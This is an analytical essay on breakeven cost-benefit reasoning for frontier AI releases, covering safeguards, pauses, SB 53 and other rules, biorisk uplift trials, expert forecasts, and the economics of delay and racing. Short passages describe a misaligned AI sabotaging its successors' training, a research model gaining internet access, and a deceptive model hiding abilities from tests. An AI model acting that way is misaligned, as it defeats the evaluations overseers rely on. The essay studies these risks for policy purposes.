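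That reason identifies the harm and implies a benefit for the partners. It does not include a value for the work of non-partner biologists and security researchers whose legitimate requests Fable 5 refuses, or a probability that someone will defeat the safeguards, though Anthropic considered breaking the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

A breakeven calculation would also have treated biology and cybersecurity separately. Suppose lifting the safeguards for everyone would bring $500 million of extra benefits in each field. If the feared biological harm would cost $142 trillion, the breakeven probability is one in 284,000. If the feared cyberattack would cost $100 billion, it is one in 200. Serious cyberattacks are much more common than engineered pandemics, so keeping the safeguards in both fields may well be right, but the case for each depends on different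 evidence.

In November 2026 Anthropic stopped general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company had already said in its April notes on its policy that it was free to pause even when the policy did not require it.

The stated condition for ending the hold is based on the quality of the filters and doesn't specify a level of risk. There is also no estimate of what the public loses by waiting. If a new model would be worth $1 billion a month to users, a three-month hold is justified only if better filters lower the probability of a $142 trillion pandemic by at least about one in 47,000. That seems a modest requirement, but the same calculation would justify repeated three-month extensions unless the filters keep improving.

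Delaying general release also does little to reduce dangers inside the company. According to Anthropic's policy, sabotage by a misaligned AI is most likely, in the near term, to involve models that AI companies use heavily themselves. Such a model could interfere with the training of its successors even if it were never released to customers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a required review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases. The changes followed a pause in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Ziosi and colleagues had warned that companies' controls on internal use might be largely absent, so the new procedure is an improvement if the reviewers can block a model. OpenAI told Axios in November that its new safety requirements could slow its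 releases. Without an estimate of what is lost by delaying a release, the reviewers can't tell when further delay stops being worthwhile.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. In its June 2026 proposal for a federal law, Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition in line with California's.

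The two floors are roughly consistent, since 50 deaths at $14.2 million each come to $710 million. But they are far below the harms that dominate debates about AI. For a release with $1 billion of benefits, the breakeven probability is 100% for a $1 billion loss and about one in 142,000 for ten million deaths. The law puts both in the same category and gives no probability for either. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic" for much worse outcomes, such as existential threats. The company handles legal definitions in a separate framework, which it says also covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

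SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, report serious incidents, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. It does not require anyone to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. Such a fine is negligible for a company expecting $500 million from a release. The company also has a reason to write a vague framework, because vague commitments are harder to violate.

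The law's defenders see it mainly as a way to collect evidence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the government checks their claims. It lists New York and Illinois as states with similar frameworks. New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill that banned any release creating an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Courts might have applied something like Hand's negligence formula to that standard. The governor signed the bill only after agreeing on changes that dropped the ban and brought the bill closer to California's law.

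| Rule | Who has to show what | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and the similar state laws | The state must show that a company broke its framework or a reporting duty | No |
| EU code of practice | The company must show that the risk is acceptable by criteria it sets itself | Yes |
| White House joint commitment | The company answers to auditors and its own board | No |
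| Draft bill circulated by Anthropic | The government must show a court that catastrophic risk is imminent | Yes |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI puts more of the burden on the developer. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, a signatory has to set risk acceptance criteria in advance and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, improvements in the model after testing, and safeguards that fail. If the risk is still unacceptable with safeguards in place, the signatory must add more, hold the model back or withdraw it. It also has to give its reasons for going ahead.

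The code comes closer to breakeven analysis than any of the American rules. It suggests, as one format for a risk estimate, a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros, which is most of what a breakeven calculation needs. But a company may instead describe the risk as "moderate", and it may set its own limit. Without numbers, it is also hard to decide how large a safety margin should be. If the limit were one in 1,000 and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, the company should require an estimate below one in 10,000.

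The White House chose self-regulation. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that it focuses on independent audits and internal controls. It also provides for board oversight and leaves room for a later federal law (*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, Free Press Journal, 2026). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed it in many ways but thought it left other questions unanswered. An audit can establish whether a company followed its own procedure, but somebody still has to decide how much risk the procedure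 should allow.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published in October 2026, would have put the burden of proof on the government. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reported that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic later called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

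Imminence is a much harder test to meet than breakeven. A one-in-1,000 chance of a $142 trillion loss is an expected loss of $142 billion, more than almost any single release could be worth. But a judge could reasonably find that such an unlikely harm is not imminent. The test does protect developers from officials who block a model on a hunch. It works better for dangers with clear warning signs, such as a group already using the model to build a weapon, than for dangers that become visible only after the release.

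### Whether cost-benefit analysis suits these decisions

Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis "poorly suited to safety-critical, high-uncertainty environments". It deals poorly with harms that nobody can quantify and with effects on the wider public, both of which are central to frontier AI. Safety engineers usually set a limit on risk that no benefit can justify exceeding, then reduce the remaining risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For example, an airline can't use a route's unusual profitability to justify flying a less safe aircraft.

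The usual reply is that every release already makes this trade-off implicitly. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company with no stated risk tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders then find it difficult to examine. Suppose a company's biology filter blocks 1% of legitimate questions, and a stricter setting would catch more dangerous ones but block 5% of legitimate ones. By keeping the looser setting, the company has in effect decided that the extra safety is not worth blocking another 4% of legitimate questions.

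The reply is right that the trade-off exists, but that doesn't show that cost-benefit analysis should decide the matter. Stelling and colleagues want a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm, and a company can set one without estimating the dollar value of any benefits. A breakeven calculation would still be a useful check on that limit. If a company tolerated a one-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic costing $142 trillion, it would accept an expected loss of $14.2 billion, and few single releases are likely to be worth that much.

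## What can be estimated about catastrophic harm from AI

A limit such as one in 10,000 is useful only if someone can estimate whether a model exceeds it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggested that evaluators mostly measure how much a model helps people, and seldom the risk itself, because there are no reliable estimates for rare and severe harms. Researchers have since published several estimates of such harms. Some are good enough to narrow a decision, while others mainly show how much people disagree.

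It is easier to find evidence for the parts of an estimate than for the whole. If people cause a harm with a model's help, the loss that the model adds is roughly:

*added loss per year = attempts per year × share who get dangerous help × rise in the chance of success × loss from a success*

The share of attackers who get dangerous help from a model depends on who has access to it and how often its safeguards fail. Suppose one person tries to start a pandemic every ten years, half of those who try get past the safeguards, and the model raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%. The model then adds a one in 1,000 chance of a deliberate pandemic each year. If the rate of attempts, the share who get past the safeguards, or the increase in the chance of success is wrong by a factor of ten, the estimate is too.

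### What the trials measured

The evidence is best for dangerous capability, because researchers can run experiments on it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with their safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

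Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. People with models got further through most of the procedures, and 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

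The top of that range is the closest thing to a measured upper bound on how much a model helps an attacker, but the trial tested only laboratory work. It left out getting materials, setting up a laboratory and planning a release. If a model also raised the chance of success 1.4-fold at each of those three steps, the factor by which it raised the overall chance would be 2.7 times the factor for laboratory work alone.

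Models helped far more with tasks on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The study had only 57 participants. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

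Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing, but this probably explains only part of the gap. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations from the laboratory trial and found that the models often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, add that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

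The bound of 2.6 is therefore probably out of date. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends new trials every six months, because careful studies take too long for commercial release schedules. It adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate what happens outside them. Novices may also soon be the wrong people to test. According to Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, OpenAI had its newest model tested on how much of a simulated laboratory workflow it could carry out on its own.

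### Access, safeguards and intent

A developer knows how many accounts it has and can pay testers to attack its safeguards, so it can estimate how often known methods of attack succeed, but not how often undiscovered ones would. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses, despite the safeguards of the time. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that keeping a specialised biology tool closed may also offer little protection if a coding agent can rebuild it from limited public information.

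Intent is the hardest part to estimate. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), a Japanese article on AI and biological weapons, Anthropic has acknowledged that users asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens. But students, novelists and safety testers may ask such questions too. Companies can count suspicious requests much more easily than they can estimate how many of the people making them would go on to build a weapon.

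### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Since no experiment can measure intent, researchers ask experts to judge the whole risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% in 2028, rising to 1.5% if a model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

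The experts' median forecast was 1.25% if models let half of all non-experts make an influenza virus. With the same model capabilities, it fell to 0.4% if developers kept their weights closed and defended against jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), and companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. The experts expected these measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, but a developer planning to publish its weights can't claim that reduction.

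The medians don't show how widely the answers varied. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people a similar question, including 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the harm from attacks by individuals or very small groups by multiplying six quantities: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who could carry out an attack without being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

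| Righetti's estimate | Without the AI abilities | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| 90% range for that chance | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| 90% range for those deaths | 146 to 35,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 |

The second column assumes that models let another 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, that they help attackers plan, and that there are no new safeguards. Righetti also assumed that AI would double the rate at which capable people without a biology doctorate attempt an attack. Comparisons of relative risk miss this effect if they treat the number of attackers as fixed.

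His figures for intent rest on very little evidence. Given his 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, his results imply roughly one attack by someone able to carry it out every 130 years without AI, and one every 20 years with it. No existing record could confirm either number. The evidence on deaths is better, because past pandemics show how widely a virus can spread, but his range still runs from 100,000 to 10 million.

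The figure of 14,000 deaths is a median, and a breakeven calculation needs the mean. The two differ greatly when the upper tail is long. If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean is about four times the median, or nearly 60,000 deaths a year. An analyst who used the median would repeat the mistake Farber warned about by giving almost no weight to the most damaging possibilities.

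Eleven reviewers made their own estimates with the same model, and their medians were similar or somewhat lower. Because they started from Righetti's structure, their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would have been. Righetti also co-authored both the laboratory trial and the 2025 survey, so the three studies are not fully independent.

### Cyberattacks and loss of control

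Harm from cyberattacks is easier to estimate because they happen often. One model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. In these attacks, criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Experts estimated the factors that determine the total risk at three levels of AI capability, and the researchers combined their estimates.

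The human experts' estimates became more heavy-tailed as the assumed capability rose, which is reasonable because nobody had yet observed the most capable systems they were asked to consider. The researchers also had language models play the experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper, includes instructions that describe the model as a world-class expert who has been overconfident in the past. The simulated experts' answers stayed closer to the median and did not become more heavy-tailed as capability rose. A developer that relied on simulated experts to save time would probably understate the tail for its next model, where it most needs the estimate.

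*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares how 241 language models and 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question about the chance of an existential catastrophe.

| Who answered | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |
| Language models | 10% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

The models' answers overwhelmingly gave loss of control as the main cause. Their agreement is weak evidence, because the models were trained on much of the same text. The estimates also rose with the model's price, from 7% for a typical model costing $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% for one costing $16.

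Even with a reliable figure of this kind, a developer would not know how much risk one release adds. A total risk from AI of 5%, for example, could come equally from fifty releases, each adding about 0.1 percentage points, or entirely from one.

Breaking the risk into parts helps less with AI takeover than with terrorism, because no human has to attempt anything and there is no record of takeover attempts by AI systems from which to estimate a success rate. Tests can still put an upper bound on the risk from a model that lacks the abilities it would need. But that bound is only valid if the tests reveal what the model can do, and a deceptive system could hide an ability.

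### Dark speculation

All these estimates start from a harm that someone has already described. Ziosi and colleagues note that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for finding more of the possible harms and quantifying them.

One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, specifying who does what, where and in what order. A separate group then estimates how likely the events are and what they would cost, as underwriters do when they price insurance. An agency combines these estimates with data on real disasters, publishes the result and commissions another story.

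Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Each new story about a catastrophe moves it from the third group to the second. In their model, disasters of each type occur at random at some average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. They use three invented scenarios to show how the results form a loss distribution.

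| Scenario | Yearly rate | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large cloud provider fails for a week | 1 in 50 | $20 billion | $400 million |
| An attack disables much of a power grid | 1 in 500 | $240 billion | $480 million |
| Someone releases an engineered virus | 1 in 10,000 | $142 trillion | $14.2 billion |

The expected loss is about $15 billion a year. The chance of losing more than $100 billion in a year is about one in 480, and the chance of losing more than $1 trillion is one in 10,000. The virus accounts for 94% of the expected loss, but its rate is the least certain number in the table. If that rate were wrong by a factor of ten, the expected loss could be as low as $2.3 billion a year or as high as $143 billion.

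An analyst who doesn't go through this exercise may still think of some scenarios. One with a 25% chance of thinking of the attack on the power grid would understate the expected loss by $360 million on average. Carpenter and colleagues call this shortfall a bias, but they measure it against the underwriters' estimates rather than the true risk, and they assume that the underwriters' errors in pricing losses average out to zero. Their mathematics shows that leaving out scenarios lowers the total, without establishing that the higher total is right.

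The two groups have to be independent because people who have spent weeks on a story tend to believe it. Vivid detail makes a story more convincing, although each added detail makes it less likely to happen. Underwriters who had no part in writing the story can give it a very low rate. Carpenter and colleagues accept that if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers, the exercise could lead to a needless ban that a less imaginative analyst would have avoided.

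Estimating a disaster's rate separately from its cost makes scepticism possible but doesn't supply the missing data. If one disaster is 100 times as costly as another, it will add more to the total expected cost unless the underwriters give it a hundredth of the rate or less. Whether a rate that low is justified is the fat-tail problem again, and the underwriters have no better evidence about it than Weitzman's critics had.

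Some gaps would remain however long the exercise ran. Writers tend to imagine disasters like those they already know. The basic model leaves out harms that build up slowly, and it treats disasters as independent, although a power grid failure could also shut down banks and hospitals. A misaligned AI system might choose an action that nobody had described. For that reason, Carpenter and colleagues think some of the stories should stay secret, which would make them harder for outsiders to check.

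### Asking insurers to price AI disasters

The US Treasury already runs part of this procedure for terrorism. Every year it describes an imaginary attack and requires all but the smallest insurers of terrorism risk to estimate the losses. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware takes down a large cloud provider. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI. The terrorism insurance programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. If an AI version cost $7 million a year, it would break even by lowering the yearly chance of a $240 billion disaster by one in 34,000.

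The Treasury asks insurers to estimate the cost of an attack but not its likelihood. A loss estimate helps in finding a breakeven probability, but leaving out the likelihood weakens one of the proposal's main arguments. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible disasters, and insurers can do that only if someone asks them to estimate probabilities.

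Insurers also know most about the losses their policies cover. LaTourrette and Willis had this problem with an insurer's terrorism model, which left out schoolchildren and people at home. For AI, insurers' estimates would leave out most pandemic victims in poor countries.

Critics may doubt that an exercise built around a single attack could handle a global disaster. Carpenter and colleagues reply that insurers have to think about the damage from bioweapons and cyberattacks whether or not AI plays a part, and that people once considered terrorism uninsurable too. This reply is convincing for a cloud failure but not for human extinction, because there would be no insurers or claims afterward.

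### Whether the numbers mislead

One objection to asking experts is that they anchor on the past. Carpenter and colleagues call this the Lucretius problem, the habit of treating the worst event on record as the worst that can happen. The 2025 survey offers some support for this objection. Most participants expected models to match top virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

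A developer can't simply use the forecast for its model's test score as the risk. Experts had put the risk at 1.5% if a model passed the test, and o3 passed it. That conditional forecast could still be right even though they got the date wrong. But when Parry and colleagues asked a different group months later, the median was still 0.3%. The second group may have thought the test was a poor guide to real attacks, or expected better safeguards.

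Experts also overestimate. Before the laboratory trial ended, the median forecaster predicted that 27% of the people with models would complete the core tasks, and virologists predicted 40%, but only 5% did. Because experts err in both directions, doubling or halving every estimate would not correct their errors. More trials that produce results within months would help more, because they show whose judgement deserves weight. The 15 people who predicted this trial best put the risk of an epidemic at 0.18%, then lowered their estimate to 0.10% after seeing the results. However, people who predict a trial well may not be good at predicting an event that happens once in several centuries.

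Another objection is that people give a number more authority than the judgement behind it. A minister could easily see a figure of 0.3% without the range of 0.005% to 1%. Pindyck made the same complaint about climate models.

Righetti replies that numbers show which premises experts disagree on. He published his model as an online calculator, so anyone who thinks he has overestimated the number of attackers can change that input and see how the result changes. Words like "low" also carry authority, but nobody can check them this way. This is a good defence of a published calculation with its ranges, but not of a single percentage in a summary or a consensus among language models.

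### Which harms allow an estimate

The premise that catastrophic harm from AI resists quantification is true of some harms and false of others.

| Harm | What the evidence allows | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware and other common cybercrime | A range, which widens for more capable models | Attacks are frequent, so the present level is known |
| An epidemic started by a lone attacker with a model's help | A range, but one that spans a factor of about 100 | Trials measure part of the capability, but intent is largely guesswork |
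| All biological attacks with a model's help | A rough lower bound | The estimate for lone attackers leaves out states and larger groups |
| A cyberattack that disables essential services | A rough lower bound on the loss, but no reliable probability | Insurers can price the damage they cover, but no comparable attack shows the rate |
| Loss of control over a model that lacks the necessary abilities | An upper bound, if the model isn't hiding what it can do | Tests can show what the model fails to do |
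| Loss of control over a more capable model | Neither a range nor a useful bound | Experts' answers run from 0% to 70%, and there is no record to correct them |
| Harms that nobody has described | Neither | There is no event to which a probability or a loss could apply |

The lower bounds are only as reliable as the estimates they are based on, and the upper bound no longer applies once a developer gives the model new tools or further training.

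## A breakeven calculation for one release

Suppose a company has finished a frontier model and can release it today or spend 90 days strengthening the safeguards first. Waiting would cost the public $5 billion in benefits. Nobody can say how much the release would raise the probability of a catastrophe, so the company works out how large that added risk would have to be to justify the wait.

If the delay removed all the added risk, the breakeven figure would be the $5 billion divided by the loss from the catastrophe, and the company should wait if the added risk exceeds that figure. The table values each death at $13 million, close to the $13.2 million that the U.S. Department of Transportation gives for a base year of 2023.

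| Worst case | Loss | Breakeven added risk |
|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage | $1 billion | 500%, which is impossible |
| A pandemic that kills 1.2 million people | $15.6 trillion | 1 in 3,100 |
| Human extinction, with 8 billion deaths | $104 quadrillion | 1 in 21 million |

Preventing a $1 billion event couldn't justify a delay that costs $5 billion, even if the release made the event certain. An event can therefore meet California's legal floor for catastrophic damage and still be too small to justify waiting. Unless the loss exceeds $5 billion, or about 385 deaths, no increase in risk is large enough to justify the delay.

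The breakeven risk depends mostly on the choice of worst case. Replacing the pandemic, which has about the death toll of Covid-19 in the United States, with extinction lowers the breakeven risk by a factor of almost 7,000. Moving from the lowest to the highest value of a statistical life in the health department's range only lowers the pandemic figure from 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 5,200. A company that wants to release a model can therefore describe the danger as a cyberattack and get a very different result from an opponent who describes it as extinction, even if both do the arithmetic correctly.

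It is better to add up the expected losses from all three scenarios. Say the release adds a 1 in 10 chance of the cyberattack, a 1 in 10,000 chance of the pandemic and a 1 in 100 million chance of extinction. The expected loss is about $2.7 billion, so the company should release. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 30 million instead, the total rises to $5.1 billion and the company should wait. Adding up the losses stops anyone from picking a convenient scenario, but the decision then depends on which of two extinction probabilities is right, and nobody could determine that from any evidence.

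### When delay removes only part of the risk

Ninety days of work will not make a dangerous model safe. The calculation therefore needs another term:

*breakeven added risk = benefit lost ÷ (share of the added risk that delay removes × loss)*

If the delay removes only a tenth of the added risk, the breakeven figure rises tenfold, to about 1 in 310 for the pandemic and 1 in 2.1 million for extinction. A company that puts the added risk of the pandemic at 1 in 1,000 should wait if the delay removes all of that risk, but release now if it removes only a tenth.

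The risk a delay removes depends mostly on what the company does with the time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. If the laboratory puts all of it into safety research, the danger from a given model halves every 2.9 months in Gan's main scenario, so a 90-day delay would remove about half. If the danger took 20 months to halve, the same delay would remove only a tenth.

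The 2.9-month figure comes from fitting the model to one forecasting group's judgements about loss of control. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Filters against misuse may well improve at a different rate.

If safety work does halve the danger every 90 days, each further delay removes less risk. In the pandemic case, the first 90 days of delay break even at an added risk of about 1 in 1,600. The next 90 days remove only a quarter of the original risk, so if they also cost $5 billion, they break even at 1 in 780. A company that believed the added risk was 1 in 1,000 should wait 90 days and then release.

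Delay can also help without any safety progress. If the company will replace the model two years from now regardless of when it is released, releasing it 90 days late removes about an eighth of the time in which people can misuse it. This doesn't work for open weights, because nobody can retire the copies.

### Twenty releases and ten experts

Companies release many models, so a risk of 1 in 3,100 per release accumulates. Twenty independent releases a year, each adding that much risk, would create about a 0.6% chance of the pandemic each year and a 6% chance over ten years.

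Each release breaks even in expected value, so the twenty together do too, with $100 billion of benefits a year and 7,700 expected deaths valued at $100 billion. The public might still refuse a 6% chance of such a pandemic in a decade. A regulator that wanted to keep the total yearly chance to 0.1% would have to limit each release to about 1 in 20,000, even if that meant blocking some that pass the breakeven test.

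Risks can add up in the same way under a limit that sounds strict. Gan discusses a proposal to cap the existential risk from each frontier company at 1% a month. A company that stayed at the cap would have about an 11% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a year.

Adding up separate estimates can also miss most of the risk. If three companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, each can truthfully say that its model added almost no risk, because the other two were available anyway. The sum of those three estimates is close to zero, although the three releases together may have raised the risk considerably.

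When experts disagree, the decision can also depend on how the company combines their estimates. Suppose nine experts in ten put the added risk of the pandemic at 1 in a million and the tenth puts it at 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 1,000, which is above the breakeven figure of 1 in 3,100, so the company should wait. But the median is 1 in a million, which favours release by a wide margin.

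Almost all of the average used in the expected-value calculation comes from the tenth expert. That doesn't make the average wrong, since this expert may know something that the others missed. With equal weights, the tenth expert has 10%, and the company should wait unless that weight falls below about 3%. The company can therefore focus on examining this expert's reasons and leave the small differences among the other nine alone.

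These complications interact. If the delay also removes only a tenth of the risk, the breakeven figure is 1 in 310, and the experts' average of 1 in 1,000 now falls below it.

### What the public loses in 90 days

The $5 billion is easier to estimate than the risk, but a company that looks only at its accounts will underestimate it. Collis, an economist, estimated that generative AI was worth $97 billion to American consumers in 2024 beyond what they paid, compared with about $7 billion of revenue. If the $5 billion splits in the same proportion, only about $340 million of it is revenue.

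*What is Generative AI Worth?* estimated that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by March 2026. The study offered people money to give up all AI chatbots for a month, found that users wanted $124.50 on average, and multiplied that by 115 million users. At that rate, all chatbots combined are worth about $42 billion to these users over 90 days. To be worth $5 billion in that time, a new model would have to add about an eighth to that value. That is a lot for one release, though the survey leaves out businesses and the rest of the world.

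A minority of users account for most of this value. The median user wanted $11.40, and if everyone had given that answer, all chatbots together would be worth about $4 billion over 90 days. In Collis's data, 44% of users would give up the tools for a month for $1, while 12% turned down $400. The average is the right figure for calculating a total, but it depends heavily on how seriously the people with the highest answers took the question.

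A company should also separate the benefits that delay destroys from those it postpones. A student who needs help this week gains nothing from a model that arrives in three months, but a scientific result that comes 90 days late keeps nearly all its value. At a discount rate of 3%, postponing $5 billion of results by 90 days costs $36 million. If delay merely postponed all the benefits, the breakeven risk for the pandemic would fall from 1 in 3,100 to 1 in 430,000.

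Delaying a release does far more harm if the model could have saved people who die in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, so going without better technology also has risks. About 15 million people die in 90 days. If an earlier release would prevent one in 1,000 of those deaths, the delay would lead to 15,000 more deaths, a loss valued at about $200 billion. The benefit of the delay would outweigh that loss only if the added risk of the pandemic were above 1 in 78.

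Few individual models could have an effect that large. A treatment that a model helps discover must also go through trials and licensing. These may take the same time whenever they begin, so that the treatment is delayed as long as the model, or they may absorb part of the delay. A developer that counts lives saved by early release should be able to name the treatment and explain why it would arrive 90 days later if the model were delayed.

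### What rivals would do in the meantime

The company can delay only its own model. Suppose tests suggest that the model would create a 1 in 1,000 chance of the pandemic if nothing like it existed, but attackers could get the same help elsewhere, so four-fifths of that risk would exist anyway. The model then adds a risk of 1 in 5,000, which is below the breakeven of 1 in 3,100, so the company seems free to release it.

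But ordinary users can switch to a rival too. If they could get four-fifths of the benefit elsewhere, the delay costs the public only $1 billion and the breakeven risk falls to about 1 in 15,600, so the company should now wait. A developer will release too readily if it subtracts the harms that rivals' models would make possible anyway but not the benefits they would provide.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* models how quickly different groups find substitutes. In its illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to get a comparable model by theft, purchase or other means, and ordinary defenders need 1.43 years. Within 90 days, 21% of the attackers and 16% of the defenders would have a substitute, so a 90-day delay would hold back most of both groups. If the attackers needed only three months on average, 63% of them would have a substitute by then, and the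 delay would mainly hold back the defenders. It would also hold back amateurs, who have little chance of finding a substitute.

The company could use the 90 days to give selected defenders early access. This creates a real head start only if they finish deploying protection before attackers find a substitute. In the baseline case, where the selected defenders need about five months on average, the paper's formula gives a 42% chance that they finish first and within the 90 days. If they need two years and attackers need three months, the chance is 7%, and waiting forever would raise it only to 11%.

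None of these rates is based on measurements, and the paper's policy rankings depend heavily on how wide its input ranges are. Keeping a model under controlled access was the best of four policies in 8% of the cases tested with narrow ranges and in 32% of those tested with wide ones.

Delay can also create risks. People keep using existing models, whose safeguards may be worse than the new one's, and a less careful rival may catch up. Gan cites an estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, so a 90-day halt in development would use up between three-eighths and three-quarters of that lead. A company that delays only the release and keeps training would lose less of its lead. If the delay lowers the risk from the company's own model by 1 in 2,000 but raises the risk from a rival's by 1 in 4,000, the net reduction is 1 in 4,000, which is too small to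 justify a $5 billion loss.

A company in a race may ignore the catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that if a catastrophe would cost every competitor the same amount, that cost has no effect on when they deploy. Suppose a company expects to earn $3 billion by releasing first or $1 billion by releasing second, and to lose $10 billion from a catastrophe in either case. Its expected net loss is still $2 billion smaller if it releases first.

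The argument assumes that the danger is the same whoever leads. If waiting would make a catastrophe less likely, the expected losses no longer cancel. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, whom Gilson (2026) interviewed, described the laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Each laboratory expects the others to race whatever it does, and thinks it may be safer than they are. That belief makes racing look responsible as well as profitable to every laboratory that holds it, even though they can't all be safer than the others.

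### What economists have calculated for AI as a whole

Economists have made similar calculations about AI in general, where both the benefits and the losses are much larger than for a single release. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how high a one-off chance of extinction would be worth accepting for AI that raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. Instead of pricing the deaths in dollars, he compared total welfare with and without the technology:

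*breakeven extinction risk = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)*

The answer depends mainly on risk aversion and on whether AI also lengthens lives.

| Risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth, and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

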